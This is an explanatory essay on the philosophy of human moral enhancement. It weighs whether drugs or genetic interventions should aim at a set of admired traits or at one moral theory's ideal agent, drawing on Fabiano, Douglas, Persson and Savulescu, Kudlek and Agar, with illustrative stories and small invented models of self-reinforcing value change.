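# What should moral enhancement aim at: a set of moral traits or a single moral theory?

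## Moral enhancement and the choice of a target

Moral enhancement is the use of technology, which might be a drug, electrical brain stimulation or genetic selection, to make people morally better. In their encyclopaedia entry *Moral enhancement*, Forsberg and Douglas give typical examples: drugs that reduce aggression or unconscious racial bias, and drugs that strengthen empathy. The philosophical debate began with two articles in 2008, and more than a hundred others followed within ten years. Much of the debate concerns technologies that nobody has built yet.

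Anyone designing a moral enhancement would have to choose its target, meaning the trait, disposition or ideal of a good agent that it should bring about. The target could be a set of traits that psychologists can measure and most people admire, such as honesty or cooperativeness. It could also be the ideal person according to a single moral theory, which is a general account of what makes acts right or outcomes good.

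The usual definitions of moral enhancement leave open whether it should aim at a set of moral traits or a single moral theory. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, defines it as a technological intervention reasonably expected to improve moral behaviour or motives. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2018), in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, ask instead whether the person becomes a morally better agent. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, are stricter about motives and hold that someone who behaves well only for fear of punishment has not become morally better. All three definitions use the word "better" or "improve", and the disagreement about targets is about what counts as moral improvement.

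The standard small example of moral enhancement is a judge in a multi-ethnic part of the United States who notices in himself a hostile reaction to African-Americans, thinks it wrong, and takes a drug that weakens it. If the drug works only during trials, say by keeping his brain from processing a defendant's skin colour, he has undergone moral enhancement, but his hostility is unchanged outside the courtroom. A stronger drug might make race irrelevant to him everywhere, with neighbours and job applicants as well as defendants. Fabiano calls this deep moral enhancement, meaning a significant change to a human trait, made by technology and aimed directly at morally better behaviour or motives. By a trait he means a general and stable pattern of behaviour, thought or emotion.

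He adds a second, societal version of the definition. A drug that made one person 10% more likely to cooperate would hardly matter, since plenty of people are already that cooperative. But giving the drug to a large share of the population would push humanity outside its normal range, which also counts as deep enhancement. Better short-term memory does not count, even if it happens to improve someone's moral decisions. Neither does most moral education, which may get people to give up a seat on the train without changing how they cooperate in general. The choice of target matters most for deep enhancement, because a mistake about the courtroom drug would affect only what happens in court.

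### Why people proposed it

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, philosophers at Gothenburg and Oxford, argue that human beings evolved in small groups and acquired the dispositions that make such groups work: generosity, a sense of fairness, and a wish to punish cheats. These dispositions extend poorly to foreigners and future generations, while technology gives more and more people the power to do enormous damage. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, summarise Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper as arguing that moral enhancement has to come first, because drugs that made everyone cleverer would also make a morally corrupt minority better able to do harm. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu extended the argument to the future of the planet and doubted that education and social reform could change people's motives fast enough. One chapter, *Moral Enhancement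 as a Possible Way Out*, treats climate change as the immediate problem and argues that democracies will not stop it unless their citizens care more about foreigners and people not yet born.

Part of the argument rests on the premise that harming is easier than helping. Anyone with a car can kill dozens of people on a crowded street in minutes, but hardly anyone can save dozens that fast. John Harris, a bioethicist and the argument's most persistent critic, replied with counterexamples, such as stopping a bomber on a plane or giving a large sum to charity. Fabiano thinks that trading examples cannot settle a claim about what is easier in general, which seems right. The practical case for more cooperation between nations may require only the narrower claim that a few people or states can now do damage that nobody could repair.

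Persson and Savulescu name two targets, altruism and a sense of justice. Their reason for pairing them draws on moral theory, even though the pair looks like a short list of admirable traits. They added justice because a world with the greatest possible total well-being, which altruism alone might aim for, could still leave some people far worse off than others, and many would call that unfair. They did not define justice, which people variously take to mean getting what one deserves, having what one has a right to, or equality. They left that question to moral reasoning, which they think has to accompany any drug.

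The other founding proposal was much more modest. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, wanted a counter-example to the view that using biomedical means to improve healthy people is always wrong. He imagined a man, Smith, who has some bad motives and can take a pill that weakens the emotion behind them. Smith chooses freely, for the best possible reasons, and the pill has no side effects. Douglas argued that it is permissible for Smith to take it. On his account, a change is a moral enhancement if the person can expect to have morally better motives, "taken in sum", than they would have had without it.

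Douglas tried to get around the disagreement over targets. Some philosophers think that the best motives come from reasoning and others that they come from sympathy, and he did not choose between them. He looked instead for "counter-moral emotions", feelings that are bad motives or interfere with good ones on any plausible view, and offered racial aversion and violent impulses as candidates. But an aggressive impulse may be just what one needs on seeing somebody attacked in the street. A strict follower of Immanuel Kant might also object that feelings lie outside the will, so changing them cannot improve anybody's motives. Douglas answered that a feeling can still corrupt reasoning, and that weakening it may let a person reason properly. He gave no full reply to the stricter Kantian, who denies that reasoning open to such interference belongs to the will at all.

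His strategy is probably the safest in the literature, because people who agree on little else can agree that racial hatred is bad. It helps less with the problems that worry Persson and Savulescu, because not everyone condemns ordinary partiality towards one's own country or children. A designer who wants more cooperation across borders has to say how much of that partiality should remain.

### Moral theories and a theory of virtue

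Three families of moral theory supply most of the ideals in this debate. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. On the simplest reading, then, the ideal agent is someone who produces well-being efficiently, whatever their other traits.

According to Kantian ethics, a person acts rightly only by acting on principles that everyone could follow as a universal law. In the strict version that Douglas discusses, only a will guided by such reasoning can be morally good, and kind feelings have no moral worth.

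Virtue ethics, whose best-known early proponent is Aristotle, bases right and wrong on the virtues. Many of its defenders say the right act is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances. Critics object that this gives no formula for cases where two virtues conflict, as kindness and honesty often do.

Someone who wants to enhance traits such as honesty need not be a virtue ethicist. The philosopher Julia Driver distinguishes virtue ethics, which tries to base all of ethics on judgments about virtue, from virtue theory, which only gives an account of what the virtues are. A utilitarian can have a virtue theory, and may count honesty as a virtue because honest people tend to do more good than dishonest ones. A Kantian may count it as one for a different reason.

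Fabiano adopts this distinction and defines virtues as traits conducive to the good. He calls virtue theory descriptive, and recommends it for guiding deep moral enhancement without claiming that virtue is the foundation of morality. The label "descriptive" fits a little loosely, because identifying traits that lead to the good requires some idea of the good. Fabiano grants that hard cases will still require a theory of the good, but he would begin with well-researched traits that nearly everyone finds desirable, and use the theory when those are not enough. He returned to the proposal in *Virtue theory for moral enhancement* (2021), an article in *AJOB Neuroscience*.

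The alternative is to begin with a moral theory, work out what its ideal agent would be like, and then look for a drug or gene that brings people closer to that ideal. Researchers who do this know from the start what the enhancement is for and can, at least in principle, rank any two results, which they couldn't do with only a list of good traits and no complete rule for trading one against another.

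### A pill that increases cooperation

Fabiano illustrates the difference with Jim, a man about to take a pill that makes him more cooperative, meaning more likely to pursue whatever outcome gives the largest total benefit to everyone involved. On a simple utilitarian view, Jim should take as much as he needs to become more cooperative. A designer who begins with traits would first ask what else the pill changes. It might increase parochialism, the tendency to favour one's own group, sometimes in ways that harm others. It might also make Jim less willing to punish cheats when doing so leaves him worse off, and such punishment helps to sustain cooperation.

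Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that everyone in Jim's town takes the pill, and that each tablet per person adds 10 units of well-being inside the town but also makes the townspeople harsher towards the next town. This harm grows with the square of the dose, from 1 unit at one tablet to 4 at two and 9 at three. The net benefit of *d* tablets is then 10*d* − *d*², which peaks at 25 units with five tablets and falls back to zero at ten. A designer who considers only the benefit inside the town will go on to ten. One who suspects a link between cooperation and parochialism, but has not measured it, might start with one or two tablets and monitor the effect on the next town.

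But a utilitarian who knew about the harm would also stop at five tablets, because the neighbours' well-being counts as much as anyone's. The error at ten tablets was therefore about the facts rather than the moral theory. Fabiano concedes that utilitarians can add such facts, but he thinks they would add them late, whereas someone working with virtues would look for them from the start. In this example, then, the disagreement is about working habits. Habits can matter a great deal when the side effects are unknown, though a careful utilitarian could adopt the better ones.

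The two sides can also recommend different doses even when they agree about the neighbours and about every effect of the pill. The pill makes Jim pursue the largest total. If he must choose between giving one person 100 units, with nothing for nine others, and giving each of the ten 9 units, a high enough dose will make him choose the first, because 100 is more than 90. The simplest kind of utilitarian would say the pill has worked. Persson and Savulescu, who put justice beside altruism for this sort of reason, could say that Jim has taken too much.

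Even when moral theories do not conflict, more of a good trait is not always better. Earp and colleagues compare moral capacities with hearing, because sharper hearing is bad for someone stuck in a noisy place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) treats such trade-offs as normal, because biomedical enhancements alter particular capacities and leave the rest of the person unchanged. It is doubtful that greater altruism would be an improvement if it left someone unable to look after himself.

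### What nobody yet knows

Fabiano traces the risks of deep moral enhancement to three kinds of uncertainty. One is moral uncertainty in the usual sense. Philosophers do not know which moral theory is correct, so they do not know which ideal agent an enhancement should aim at. In Jim's case, the uncertainty is about whether the largest sum is the right thing to pursue at all.

Scientists are also unsure how human moral psychology works. Fabiano argues that moral traits are harder to describe than memory or physique, because a long series of evolutionary and historical accidents shaped them. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a drug could make a person more cooperative without affecting their parochialism.

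The long-term effects on the person and on everyone else also matter. A pill that looks harmless in one person may have quite different effects when half a country takes it for twenty years. Mistakes may be hard to correct, since an enhanced person might want more of the same change or refuse to undo it.

These uncertainties affect the two ways of choosing a target differently. An approach based on a single moral theory depends heavily on that theory being right. Starting from traits reduces this dependence but relies more on psychology, because the traits must be real, measurable and reasonably well understood. Neither approach reduces the uncertainty about long-term effects. In response, Fabiano proposes five requirements for a safe framework. One, which he calls practical robustness, is that the framework should be unlikely to recommend something catastrophic even if its moral assumptions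 are wrong or incomplete.

Philosophical argument bears mainly on the moral question. It can show that almost nobody would want to become a theory's ideal agent, or that a list of traits implicitly depends on a theory, but it cannot show what a drug does. Experiments can show that a drug caused a change by comparing people who took it with people who did not, though only for as long as researchers keep observing them. Experiments also need a measure, such as social value orientation, a psychological scale of how much weight a person gives to others' gains relative to their own. Research with such scales can establish whether a trait is stable enough to serve as a target, but not whether a higher score is morally better. Simulations can follow thousands of imaginary people through many rounds of enhancement, which no ethics committee would allow with real people, but the results are only as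 reliable as the assumptions behind them. Surveys can show which traits people admire and which changes they would accept for themselves. These findings are more relevant to whether anyone would take Jim's pill than to whether they should.

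## Why a mistake in moral enhancement may grow or become permanent

Someone who gets headaches from a memory pill can stop taking it and has good reason to. A pill that changes what people care about could also change whether they want to stop. Fabiano argues in his 2018 thesis that this makes deep moral enhancement riskier than most other kinds of enhancement, and he makes the argument more precise in *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions* (2020).

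Fabiano calls moral traits fragile, meaning that changing them tends to have results further from what anyone could reasonably expect than changing a physical or cognitive trait does. We can judge that something is fragile without predicting what will happen to it, just as we know that a porcelain dish is more fragile than a stuffed toy in a toddler's hands without knowing how the dish will break. Fabiano expects mistakes, and two features of moral traits could make them hard to correct. One is self-reinforcement, the tendency of an enhancement to make the person want more change in the same direction. The other is irreversibility, by which Fabiano means that the person is unwilling to go back, even if a doctor could undo the change or somebody could force him to have it undone. Neither feature is bad in itself. For example, it isn't a problem if someone who has become honest doesn't want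 to be dishonest again.

### Steve and his pills

Fabiano explains the danger with two stories about a man called Steve, whose values he admits to having oversimplified. Steve thinks all violence is wrong, but that life on Earth is worthwhile despite it. Extreme injustice sometimes makes him want to hit back, and he wishes it didn't, so he takes a pill that makes him less aggressive. Afterwards he thinks violence is even worse. He still occasionally wonders whether some other good might outweigh it, but he has come to despise the thought, so he takes another pill to get rid of it. After enough pills, he would sacrifice everything else for peace and thinks no number of happy lives could make up for the violence on Earth. He now favours human extinction, which he did not want when he took the first pill.

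In the second story, Steve commits himself to stopping after one moderate change. The pill reduces his aggression, but it also weakens his outrage at injustice, so world poverty bothers him less and he does less to fight it. Before taking the pill, he would have wanted to reverse this effect, but now he refuses because moral outrage looks to him too much like violence.

The second story is less dramatic but probably more worrying. It requires only one dose and no strange conclusions about extinction, and Steve's friends might notice only that he is calmer.

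### How a motive could protect itself

The argument behind the stories starts from Fabiano's claim that moral traits involve higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's desire not to want cigarettes. On this view, a cooperative person wants to want outcomes that are good for everyone involved, and this general desire produces specific desires in each situation. Some philosophers think that higher-order desires, under ideal conditions, correspond to a person's values. If they are right, a drug that deeply changes someone's cooperativeness changes part of what that person values.

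Fabiano then argues that a person who cares more about some value will see more point in strengthening that concern further and less point in weakening it. People who choose to strengthen a motive already prefer having more of it to having less, so strengthening it makes them even less willing to reverse the change. A drug that made people value truthfulness more could therefore leave them unwilling to value it less and eager for another dose, until they ignored everything else that matters.

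He adds a more general reason for not going back. Anyone with a goal has reason to keep it, because a goal that nobody cares about anymore will probably not be achieved. People are not fully rational about this and sometimes let others manipulate their goals. But an enhancement that made them better at pursuing their values would probably also make them better at protecting those values.

Steve's case is a problem for the first step. Like many bad-tempered people, he wishes he did not have his aggressive impulses, so his higher-order desire already opposes them. Fabiano replies that consistent behaviour across different situations would be an odd coincidence without a higher-order desire behind it. He also says that merely blocking aggressive acts would leave the trait unchanged, as a perfectly secure prison leaves its serial killers aggressive. But a low threshold for anger could explain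 the consistency without any desire to be angry. A drug that raised the threshold would then change a trait without directly changing what the person values.

Fabiano accepts that self-reinforcement and irreversibility are less likely where an enhancement leaves higher-order desires alone. His argument therefore applies better to a pill that makes Steve think worse of violence than to one that only calms him down. Douglas's original example, a pill that weakens an emotion Smith already has reason to regret, looks like the safer kind. But it may become less safe over time, since a man who has been calm for years may come to disapprove of anger more than he used to.

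Fabiano uses brain stimulation as a real example of an intervention that creates a demand for itself. He writes that patients who control an electrode in brain regions associated with pleasure stimulate themselves compulsively and become apathetic about everything else. The medical paper he cites reports a single case, and it is a case of craving. A patient may be unable to stop pressing a button without having come to believe that pressing it is right.

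### Whether later people would know better

Fabiano recognises that his argument is a slippery slope argument, a kind that many philosophers distrust. The survey article *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes the most common variety as a prediction that if we do one thing, something highly undesirable will eventually follow. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, discusses some slopes in which the first step lowers the cost of the next. This might happen with moral enhancement once clinics had the equipment and staff for it. Fabiano's slope instead depends on a change in what people want, so he has to answer an objection from Thomas Douglas.

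In *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments*, Douglas (2010) objects that the two premises of slippery slope arguments in general are in tension. The first is that doing something mild now will lead later people to do something extreme, and the second is that we should not bring the extreme thing about. But people who choose the extreme thing will often believe that they should, and they will have lived with the mild version and heard more of the arguments. If they are better informed than we are, their choice is some evidence that the extreme thing is right.

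Douglas gives the example of a Protestant preacher in the United States who opposed the abolition of slavery because it might lead to black governors, legislators and judges. The preacher could have treated this prediction as a reason to doubt his own view, and he would have been right to, since the people who later accepted black judges were correct.

Douglas claims only that the later choice carries some weight, and he allows that stronger reasons can outweigh it. He also makes an exception for a first step that corrupts people's judgement. For example, one packet of cigarettes may lead to a lifetime of smoking, but the smoker's later choice to smoke is poor evidence that smoking is a good idea, because tobacco is addictive.

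Fabiano answers that moral enhancement is like smoking cigarettes. Experience normally improves judgement, but the first dose of an enhancement may bias a person towards taking a second. After one pill, Steve is therefore in a worse position than before to decide whether he needs another. Fabiano adds that people want to become better by their own conception of the good, and that they would lose too much of what they value now if they followed the values of their enhanced successors.

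Fabiano's appeal to present values fits poorly with his emphasis on moral uncertainty. If nobody knows which moral theory is correct, then present values probably contain errors, and a rule that protects those values will protect the errors too. The preacher could have said that he wanted society to improve according to his own conception of the good. Fabiano makes an exception for enhancements that specifically improve people's access to moral truth, but it is hard to see how anyone would identify such enhancements without already knowing much of that truth.

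The claim about bias is stronger, but we need a way to tell bias from learning. One test is whether the pill would have produced the same conviction if the conviction were false. A pill that increases Steve's horror of violence does so whether or not violence deserves it, so to that extent his new opinion is not evidence about how bad violence is. But he may also notice that quarrels at work end sooner now that he has stopped shouting, which is evidence his colleagues can check without taking the pill.

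The two influences can be present together, and then the later judgement deserves some weight but less than usual. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Steve initially sees a 20% chance that he ought to be much more of a pacifist. If he ought to be, 90% of people in his position would come to think so after taking the pill. If 90% would also come to think so when it was false, his change of mind is no evidence and he should stay at 20%. If 60% would, he should go up to about 27%, and if only 10% would, to about 69%. Fabiano has good grounds for saying that a pill can weaken the evidence from a later judgement, but he has not shown that the pill always makes that judgement worthless as evidence.

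Removing an emotion can also either improve or worsen a person's moral judgment. A judge who loses his racial hostility may well see defendants more accurately, and could test this by comparing his sentences in similar cases. Steve's outrage, however, may have made him pay attention to the poor. Losing it could leave him with the same facts about poverty and less sense of why they matter. Comparing him with people who know the same facts but have not taken the pill would help to show whether this happened. It would also help to know whether a drug with the opposite effect makes its users equally sure that they have improved. If it does, neither group's confidence is much evidence of improvement.

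The ending of Steve's first story does not depend on this dispute. Almost everyone now thinks human extinction would be terrible, and Douglas accepts that a sufficiently strong present belief can outweigh the opinion of later people. But he points out that the prediction in a slippery slope argument tends to be weak when the final step is obviously wrong, because later people can be expected to see that it is wrong and stop. Steve would have to take many pills without noticing what they were leading him towards. A milder ending, in which a whole society became rather too pacifist, would be more believable, but it is much less clear that such a society would be mistaken.

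### How strong the effect would have to be

A small invented model, which is not Fabiano's, helps to separate wanting a little more of a value from wanting ever more of it. Let *w* be the weight that a person gives to X, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the ordinary weight. Someone whose weight is *w* thinks that the ideal weight is

0.5 + *b*(*w* − 0.5),

and takes whatever dose moves them there. The number *b* is how far the person's ideal moves for each unit that they themselves have moved. If *b* is 0, the pill has no effect on the ideal, and the person still thinks that 0.5 is right.

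Suppose the first pill takes Steve from 0.5 to 0.6. His later choices depend on *b*:

| Value of *b* | After first pill | Next choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With *b* at 1.5 he goes to the maximum, and the formula would take him slightly past it if the scale did not end there. Even a first change from 0.5 to 0.51 would get him to the maximum in ten rounds. With *b* at 1 he thinks his new weight is exactly right and keeps it. With *b* at 0.5 he still thinks better of X than he did originally, but he thinks the pill took him too far, and he drifts back towards his original weight of 0.5.

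Fabiano's premises give good reason to think that someone who cares more about peace will have a more peaceful ideal, which supports a value of *b* above 0. But runaway change requires *b* to be above 1, which means that Steve's ideal moves further than Steve has. Fabiano writes that the increase raises the perceived value of a further increase. This can be read as claiming that *b* is above 1, but his reasons do not establish that.

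Losing the concerns that would have made Steve stop might push *b* above 1. In the first story, the second pill removes his thoughts about other goods, so each dose strengthens one value and weakens its competitors. If he still cared as much about his children and the poor, those concerns would limit how much he was willing to give up for peace. This is one reason Fabiano wants enhancement to keep several traits in balance.

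Fabiano considers whether a higher desire could limit the process. The pill might strengthen Steve's desire to want peace without changing a third-order desire about how strongly he should want to want it. Fabiano doubts that such desires exist or would make a difference, and asks how anyone could desire to desire orange juice while also desiring not to have that second-order desire. He may be right, but ordinary competing values limit the process without a third level, and he accepts that second-order desires can conflict.

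Irreversible change requires weaker assumptions than runaway change. Changing one's mind by taking drugs involves trouble and some risk, so people may put up with a small gap between what they are and what they would like to be. Suppose Steve does nothing unless the gap is more than 0.03. Once he reaches 0.6, he will stay there for any *b* between 0.7 and 1.3. He may think he is slightly too pacifist, or not quite pacifist enough, but not bother to change. On these assumptions, a wide range of people would keep a mistake and far fewer would enlarge it, so the second Steve story is more plausible than the first. Surveys and long-term studies would be needed to find the real value of *b*, which could differ between traits or fall as *w* approached the maximum.

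Outside pressure could also keep the process going. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi could give the money to charity, and he is comfortable with becoming 5% less reluctant, so he takes five pills. But he is now a little less opposed to murder, so he is comfortable with another 5%, and he keeps taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

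Gandhi keeps going for the money, even if he has no wish to be more murderous for its own sake. In the model, a reward might add 0.05 to Steve's choice in every round. With *b* at 1, he would then go from 0.6 to the maximum in eight rounds. With *b* at 0.5, the reward would only cancel his wish to go back, and he would stay at 0.6. Employers or governments that rewarded moral enhancement could therefore start a slide that the drug alone would not have caused.

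### Ways of stopping

Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit himself in advance by swearing to take only five pills. If he did not trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. After five pills, Gandhi would still want another, but taking it would mean breaking his oath or losing his possessions. He might also be tempted to set a new limit of ten in the same way.

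Fabiano says that such commitments would be hard to enforce if deep moral enhancement became widespread. Gandhi's commitment works only if his friend still cares about the original limit. If the friend has taken the same pills, he may approve of Gandhi going past the limit and return his possessions.

Commitments also protect better against a mistake growing than against it becoming permanent. Steve kept his promise in the second story, and it did not help him. He would have needed a different promise, perhaps that a clinic would restore his old level of aggression after a year unless both he and some unenhanced people wanted to keep the change. But at the end of the year, the clinic might face a calm, apparently reasonable man who refuses to be changed back. Somebody would then have to decide whether the earlier Steve had the right to overrule him. The decision is much easier if the treatment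 wears off unless the clinic renews it, because then nobody has to force a drug on anyone.

Other people could control the dose from the start. A doctor who had not taken the drug could ask whether Steve was still giving time or money to help the poor, and refuse a second prescription if he was not. The doctor's judgement would not change with Steve's, which removes the bias that Fabiano worries about. But the doctor may be wrong and Steve right. Steve may have learnt something from being less aggressive, and a doctor who always trusted the unenhanced view would ignore it.

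This control becomes weaker as enhancement spreads, because fewer unenhanced people are left to notice an error. Schaefer, in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, argues that large-scale direct moral enhancement suppresses dissent. He defines direct enhancement as bringing people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks correct. He prefers indirect means, such as improving reasoning in ways that reliably lead to moral improvement. A population that reasoned better could still disagree about pacifism, and so could discover that it had become too pacifist. Fabiano's exception for better access to moral truth supports a similar approach. Both proposals require somebody to know which changes in thinking are improvements. This is probably easier to test for reasoning than for pacifism, because we can check whether people spot contradictions or get the facts right.

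If the drug wore off, something like the original Steve could decide whether to take it again. If its effect lasted a week and he could not get another dose until the week after, he would decide about each dose without its influence. In the model, his weight would return to 0.5 each time, whatever the value of *b*. This seems to be the simplest safeguard, but it works only if there is a real gap between doses. Steve might order his next supply while still under the influence, or keep opinions, friends and promises that he acquired during the enhanced week. The safeguard may also limit what the drug can achieve. Solving the global problems that Persson and Savulescu worry about would probably require large numbers of people to remain more altruistic for years, which means continuous use or a permanent method such as genetic selection.

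Another reply is that human beings may be more robust than Fabiano assumes. He takes this reply from *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), in which the philosopher Allen Buchanan rejects the idea that the human organism is like a house of cards. According to Buchanan, organisms have several protections against a local failure. They often have more than one way of performing a function, which biologists call redundancy. They are also modular, so changing one system need not disturb the others. And small genetic or environmental differences often have no effect on the finished organism, which is called canalization. For example, changing the last of the three letters in a unit of genetic code often leaves the resulting protein the same.

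Fabiano answers that evolution produced these protections against recurrent threats, such as common mutations and diseases. Our ancestors never had to survive a deliberate redesign of their motives. He points out that more than 99.9% of all species have died out, mostly because their surroundings changed more than their evolved robustness could cope with. He also thinks moral traits are less modular than most, because moral thinking depends on many brain areas with different functions.

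Fabiano goes too far in claiming that organisms cannot have any robustness against completely new changes. A spare enzyme can be useful whether a mutation or a new drug has disabled the first one, even though evolution never prepared the organism for the drug. Something similar may be true of motives. If Steve helps the poor out of compassion and duty as well as outrage, he may continue to help when the outrage fades. The second story depends on outrage being his main motive. Redundant motives would not make him want to reverse the change, but they might make it matter less. Whether they would is an empirical question about how closely traits are connected, which Fabiano's evolutionary reasons cannot settle.

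Steve's pills illustrate the danger of changing a trait, aggression. Fabiano applies the same reasoning to a moral theory when he imagines a drug that makes most of humanity slightly more utilitarian. Its users might want a stronger version, and their successors a stronger one still, until the last users would disgust the first. The best place to stop would be somewhere in the middle, but nobody at that point would want to stop. The cases of Steve, the truthfulness drug and the utilitarian drug all depend on the same link between having a motive and approving of it, so they give no reason to prefer traits to theories as targets.

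The choice of target might still affect what an enhanced person would be willing to undo. If Steve had come to value non-violence for itself, learning that he now did less for the poor would give him no reason to restore his aggression. A utilitarian Steve would have a reason to restore it, because he would value peacefulness only for the well-being it produced. But he would be just as unlikely as the pacifist to take a pill that made him care less about his central value.

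## The case for building on one moral theory

The utilitarian Steve could judge his pill by something other than peacefulness, and a moral theory gives the designer of an enhancement the same advantage.

### What a theory adds to a list of traits

Suppose one drug makes people kinder but less honest, and another makes them more honest but less kind. A designer guided only by a list containing both traits cannot say which drug is better. The list settles cases where one drug is better on every trait, but such cases become rare as the list grows. If each drug is equally likely to be better on any given trait, and the traits are independent, the chance that one drug is better on all *n* traits is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 50% for two traits, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Traits that tend to rise together would make clear winners more common, but the designer would still have to decide the remaining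 cases. A utilitarian can do so by estimating how much well-being each drug would produce.

A theory can also explain why the same change is good in one person and bad in another. Kudlek (2021), in *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism*, imagines an enhancement that makes a negligent parent more altruistic towards her own children, which a utilitarian could welcome. But more altruism might also lead parents to prefer a tiny benefit to their own children over an enormous benefit to many others. A psychologist who measured only devotion to family would count both changes as successes, but a utilitarian could explain why the second is a failure.

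Building on a single moral theory makes success checkable, at least in principle, if the theory is about outcomes. Researchers could ask whether everyone affected by a moral enhancement drug, including strangers, was better off a few years later. The answer would not depend on whether anyone admired the people who took it. In practice, well-being is hard to measure and no study can follow every consequence. Success would be even harder to check under a Kantian theory, because someone who keeps a promise out of duty looks just like someone who keeps it to protect their reputation.

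Another argument is that a list of admired traits reflects the prejudices of the people who admire them. A slave-owning town might well have listed obedience among the virtues of a slave. Utilitarians can object to this because John Stuart Mill insisted that one person's happiness counts "for exactly as much as another's".

Drake (2016), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, gives a more uncomfortable modern example. A parent has $160,000 and a child with places at MIT, at $40,000 a year, and Penn State, at $30,000. She chooses MIT. The $40,000 she would have saved over four years at Penn State could have vaccinated 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa against polio, measles and three other diseases, at $14.21 a child. Most people would see nothing wrong with her choice, and many would call her a devoted mother. A survey of admired traits would therefore give a designer no reason to question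 it, whereas a utilitarian would question it at once. Having a theory does not guarantee freedom from prejudice, however, since Aristotle had one and still defended slavery.

The most basic argument is that "improvement" may have no fixed meaning without a theory. Douglas lists several things people could mean by moral enhancement, including becoming more virtuous, becoming more praiseworthy and behaving better, before he settles on having better motives. A pill could easily achieve one of these without the others. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) sorts the arguments in 85 articles into six groups, one of which concerns whether people could ever agree on what the enhancement should involve.

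Earp and colleagues accept that whether increasing a capacity makes someone morally better depends partly on which moral theory is correct. Their main example is empathy. Counsellors who feel too much of it can become too exhausted to help their clients, and donors respond more to one sick child they know about than to a larger number of anonymous patients. So they would rather strengthen people's ability to recognise when empathy is morally desirable, and to feel or suppress it accordingly. This is a better target than empathy itself, but a designer would still need to know what "morally desirable" means.

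The same difficulty arises for Persson and Savulescu, who say that moral enhancement must strengthen a person's disposition to try to do what they think they ought to do. On its own, that would make a sincere fanatic more dangerous, so they want moral reasoning to accompany the drug. They expect this reasoning to lead people to conclude that altruism should extend to all sentient beings, now and in the future, and that failing to help is not much easier to justify than doing harm. In expecting this, they rely on a good deal of moral theory.

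A designer does not need a moral theory in cases as clear as that of Douglas's judge. The argument for building on one is much stronger where two good traits conflict, or where most people share the same prejudice.

### Who actually defends a theory as the target

Persson and Savulescu's proposal for moral enhancement rests on a consequentialist theory, meaning one that judges conduct by its outcomes. Kudlek notes that people often associate moral enhancement with utilitarianism, but this theory is not utilitarian, because it counts justice separately from total well-being. In passages that Kudlek quotes, Persson and Savulescu describe a view with two levels. The basic level consists of principles of universal beneficence and justice, which they take to be true. The second consists of the commonsense rules that people live by, which they call "literally false" but worth accepting because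 people who accept them bring about better results. They want to extend commonsense morality only modestly, not to turn people into utilitarians.

Kudlek asks whether a utilitarian should support this programme. Much of her case for it follows Persson and Savulescu's reasons for not relying on education or on making people cleverer. She then raises three doubts. Strengthening commonsense morality might strengthen gut reactions at the expense of the careful reasoning that utilitarians prefer. People made more altruistic might help only their own group. And people with a stronger sense of justice might refuse to sacrifice one innocent person to save many.

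She concludes that direct utilitarians, who judge each act by its own results, are unlikely to support moral enhancement. Indirect utilitarians, who judge acts by whether they follow from the rules or motives that do the most good in the long run, may have good reason to support it. This complicates the claim that a theory gives designers a clear target, because two designers could both call themselves utilitarians and disagree about whether to strengthen people's sense of justice.

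John Harris holds a view that might appeal to a Kantian. According to Fabiano, Harris thinks that moral enhancement must include an understanding of right and wrong, and that racial bias comes from mistaken beliefs, so he would rather improve people's reasoning than use drugs that act on emotions. But he argues from freedom and the importance of knowing the good, and a utilitarian could want better reasoning too. So none of these writers proposes to make people into the ideal agent of a single theory. The proposal is still worth examining, because critics of theory-based enhancement have it in mind and a designer who wanted definite answers might well be drawn to it.

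### Agar's utilitarian catastrophe

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that attempts to improve people's morality with drugs or genes would probably make it worse. In *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe*, Agar (2014) argues that moral enhancement would probably worsen the dangers of climate change and weapons of mass destruction, whereas Persson and Savulescu claim it could help save humanity from them.

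Agar's argument starts from the fact that several things contribute to a moral judgement. *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015), a companion article, includes among the contributors sympathy for a wide range of people, deeper sympathy for those one knows, reasoning, and the commitment to act on one's conclusions. Agar thinks good judgement depends on their relative strengths. A psychopath would judge better with a normal amount of empathy, but a normal person with extra empathy would judge worse. He expects biomedical methods to strengthen some contributors and leave others much as they were, whereas long reflection on a moral problem usually improves people in a more balanced way. He concludes that enhanced people would tend to reason badly about morality, which would make them especially unsuitable to control nuclear weapons.

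Agar gives extreme examples. In one, a mother steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for her child's education, because she gives too much weight to her own child and too little to everyone else. In another, people with the opposite problem become terrorists because they are exceptionally good at following moral arguments and acting on them. One of them could be a utilitarian. Someone with stronger reasoning and commitment but only ordinary sympathy might follow an argument about total well-being to a conclusion that would horrify most people, and then act on it.

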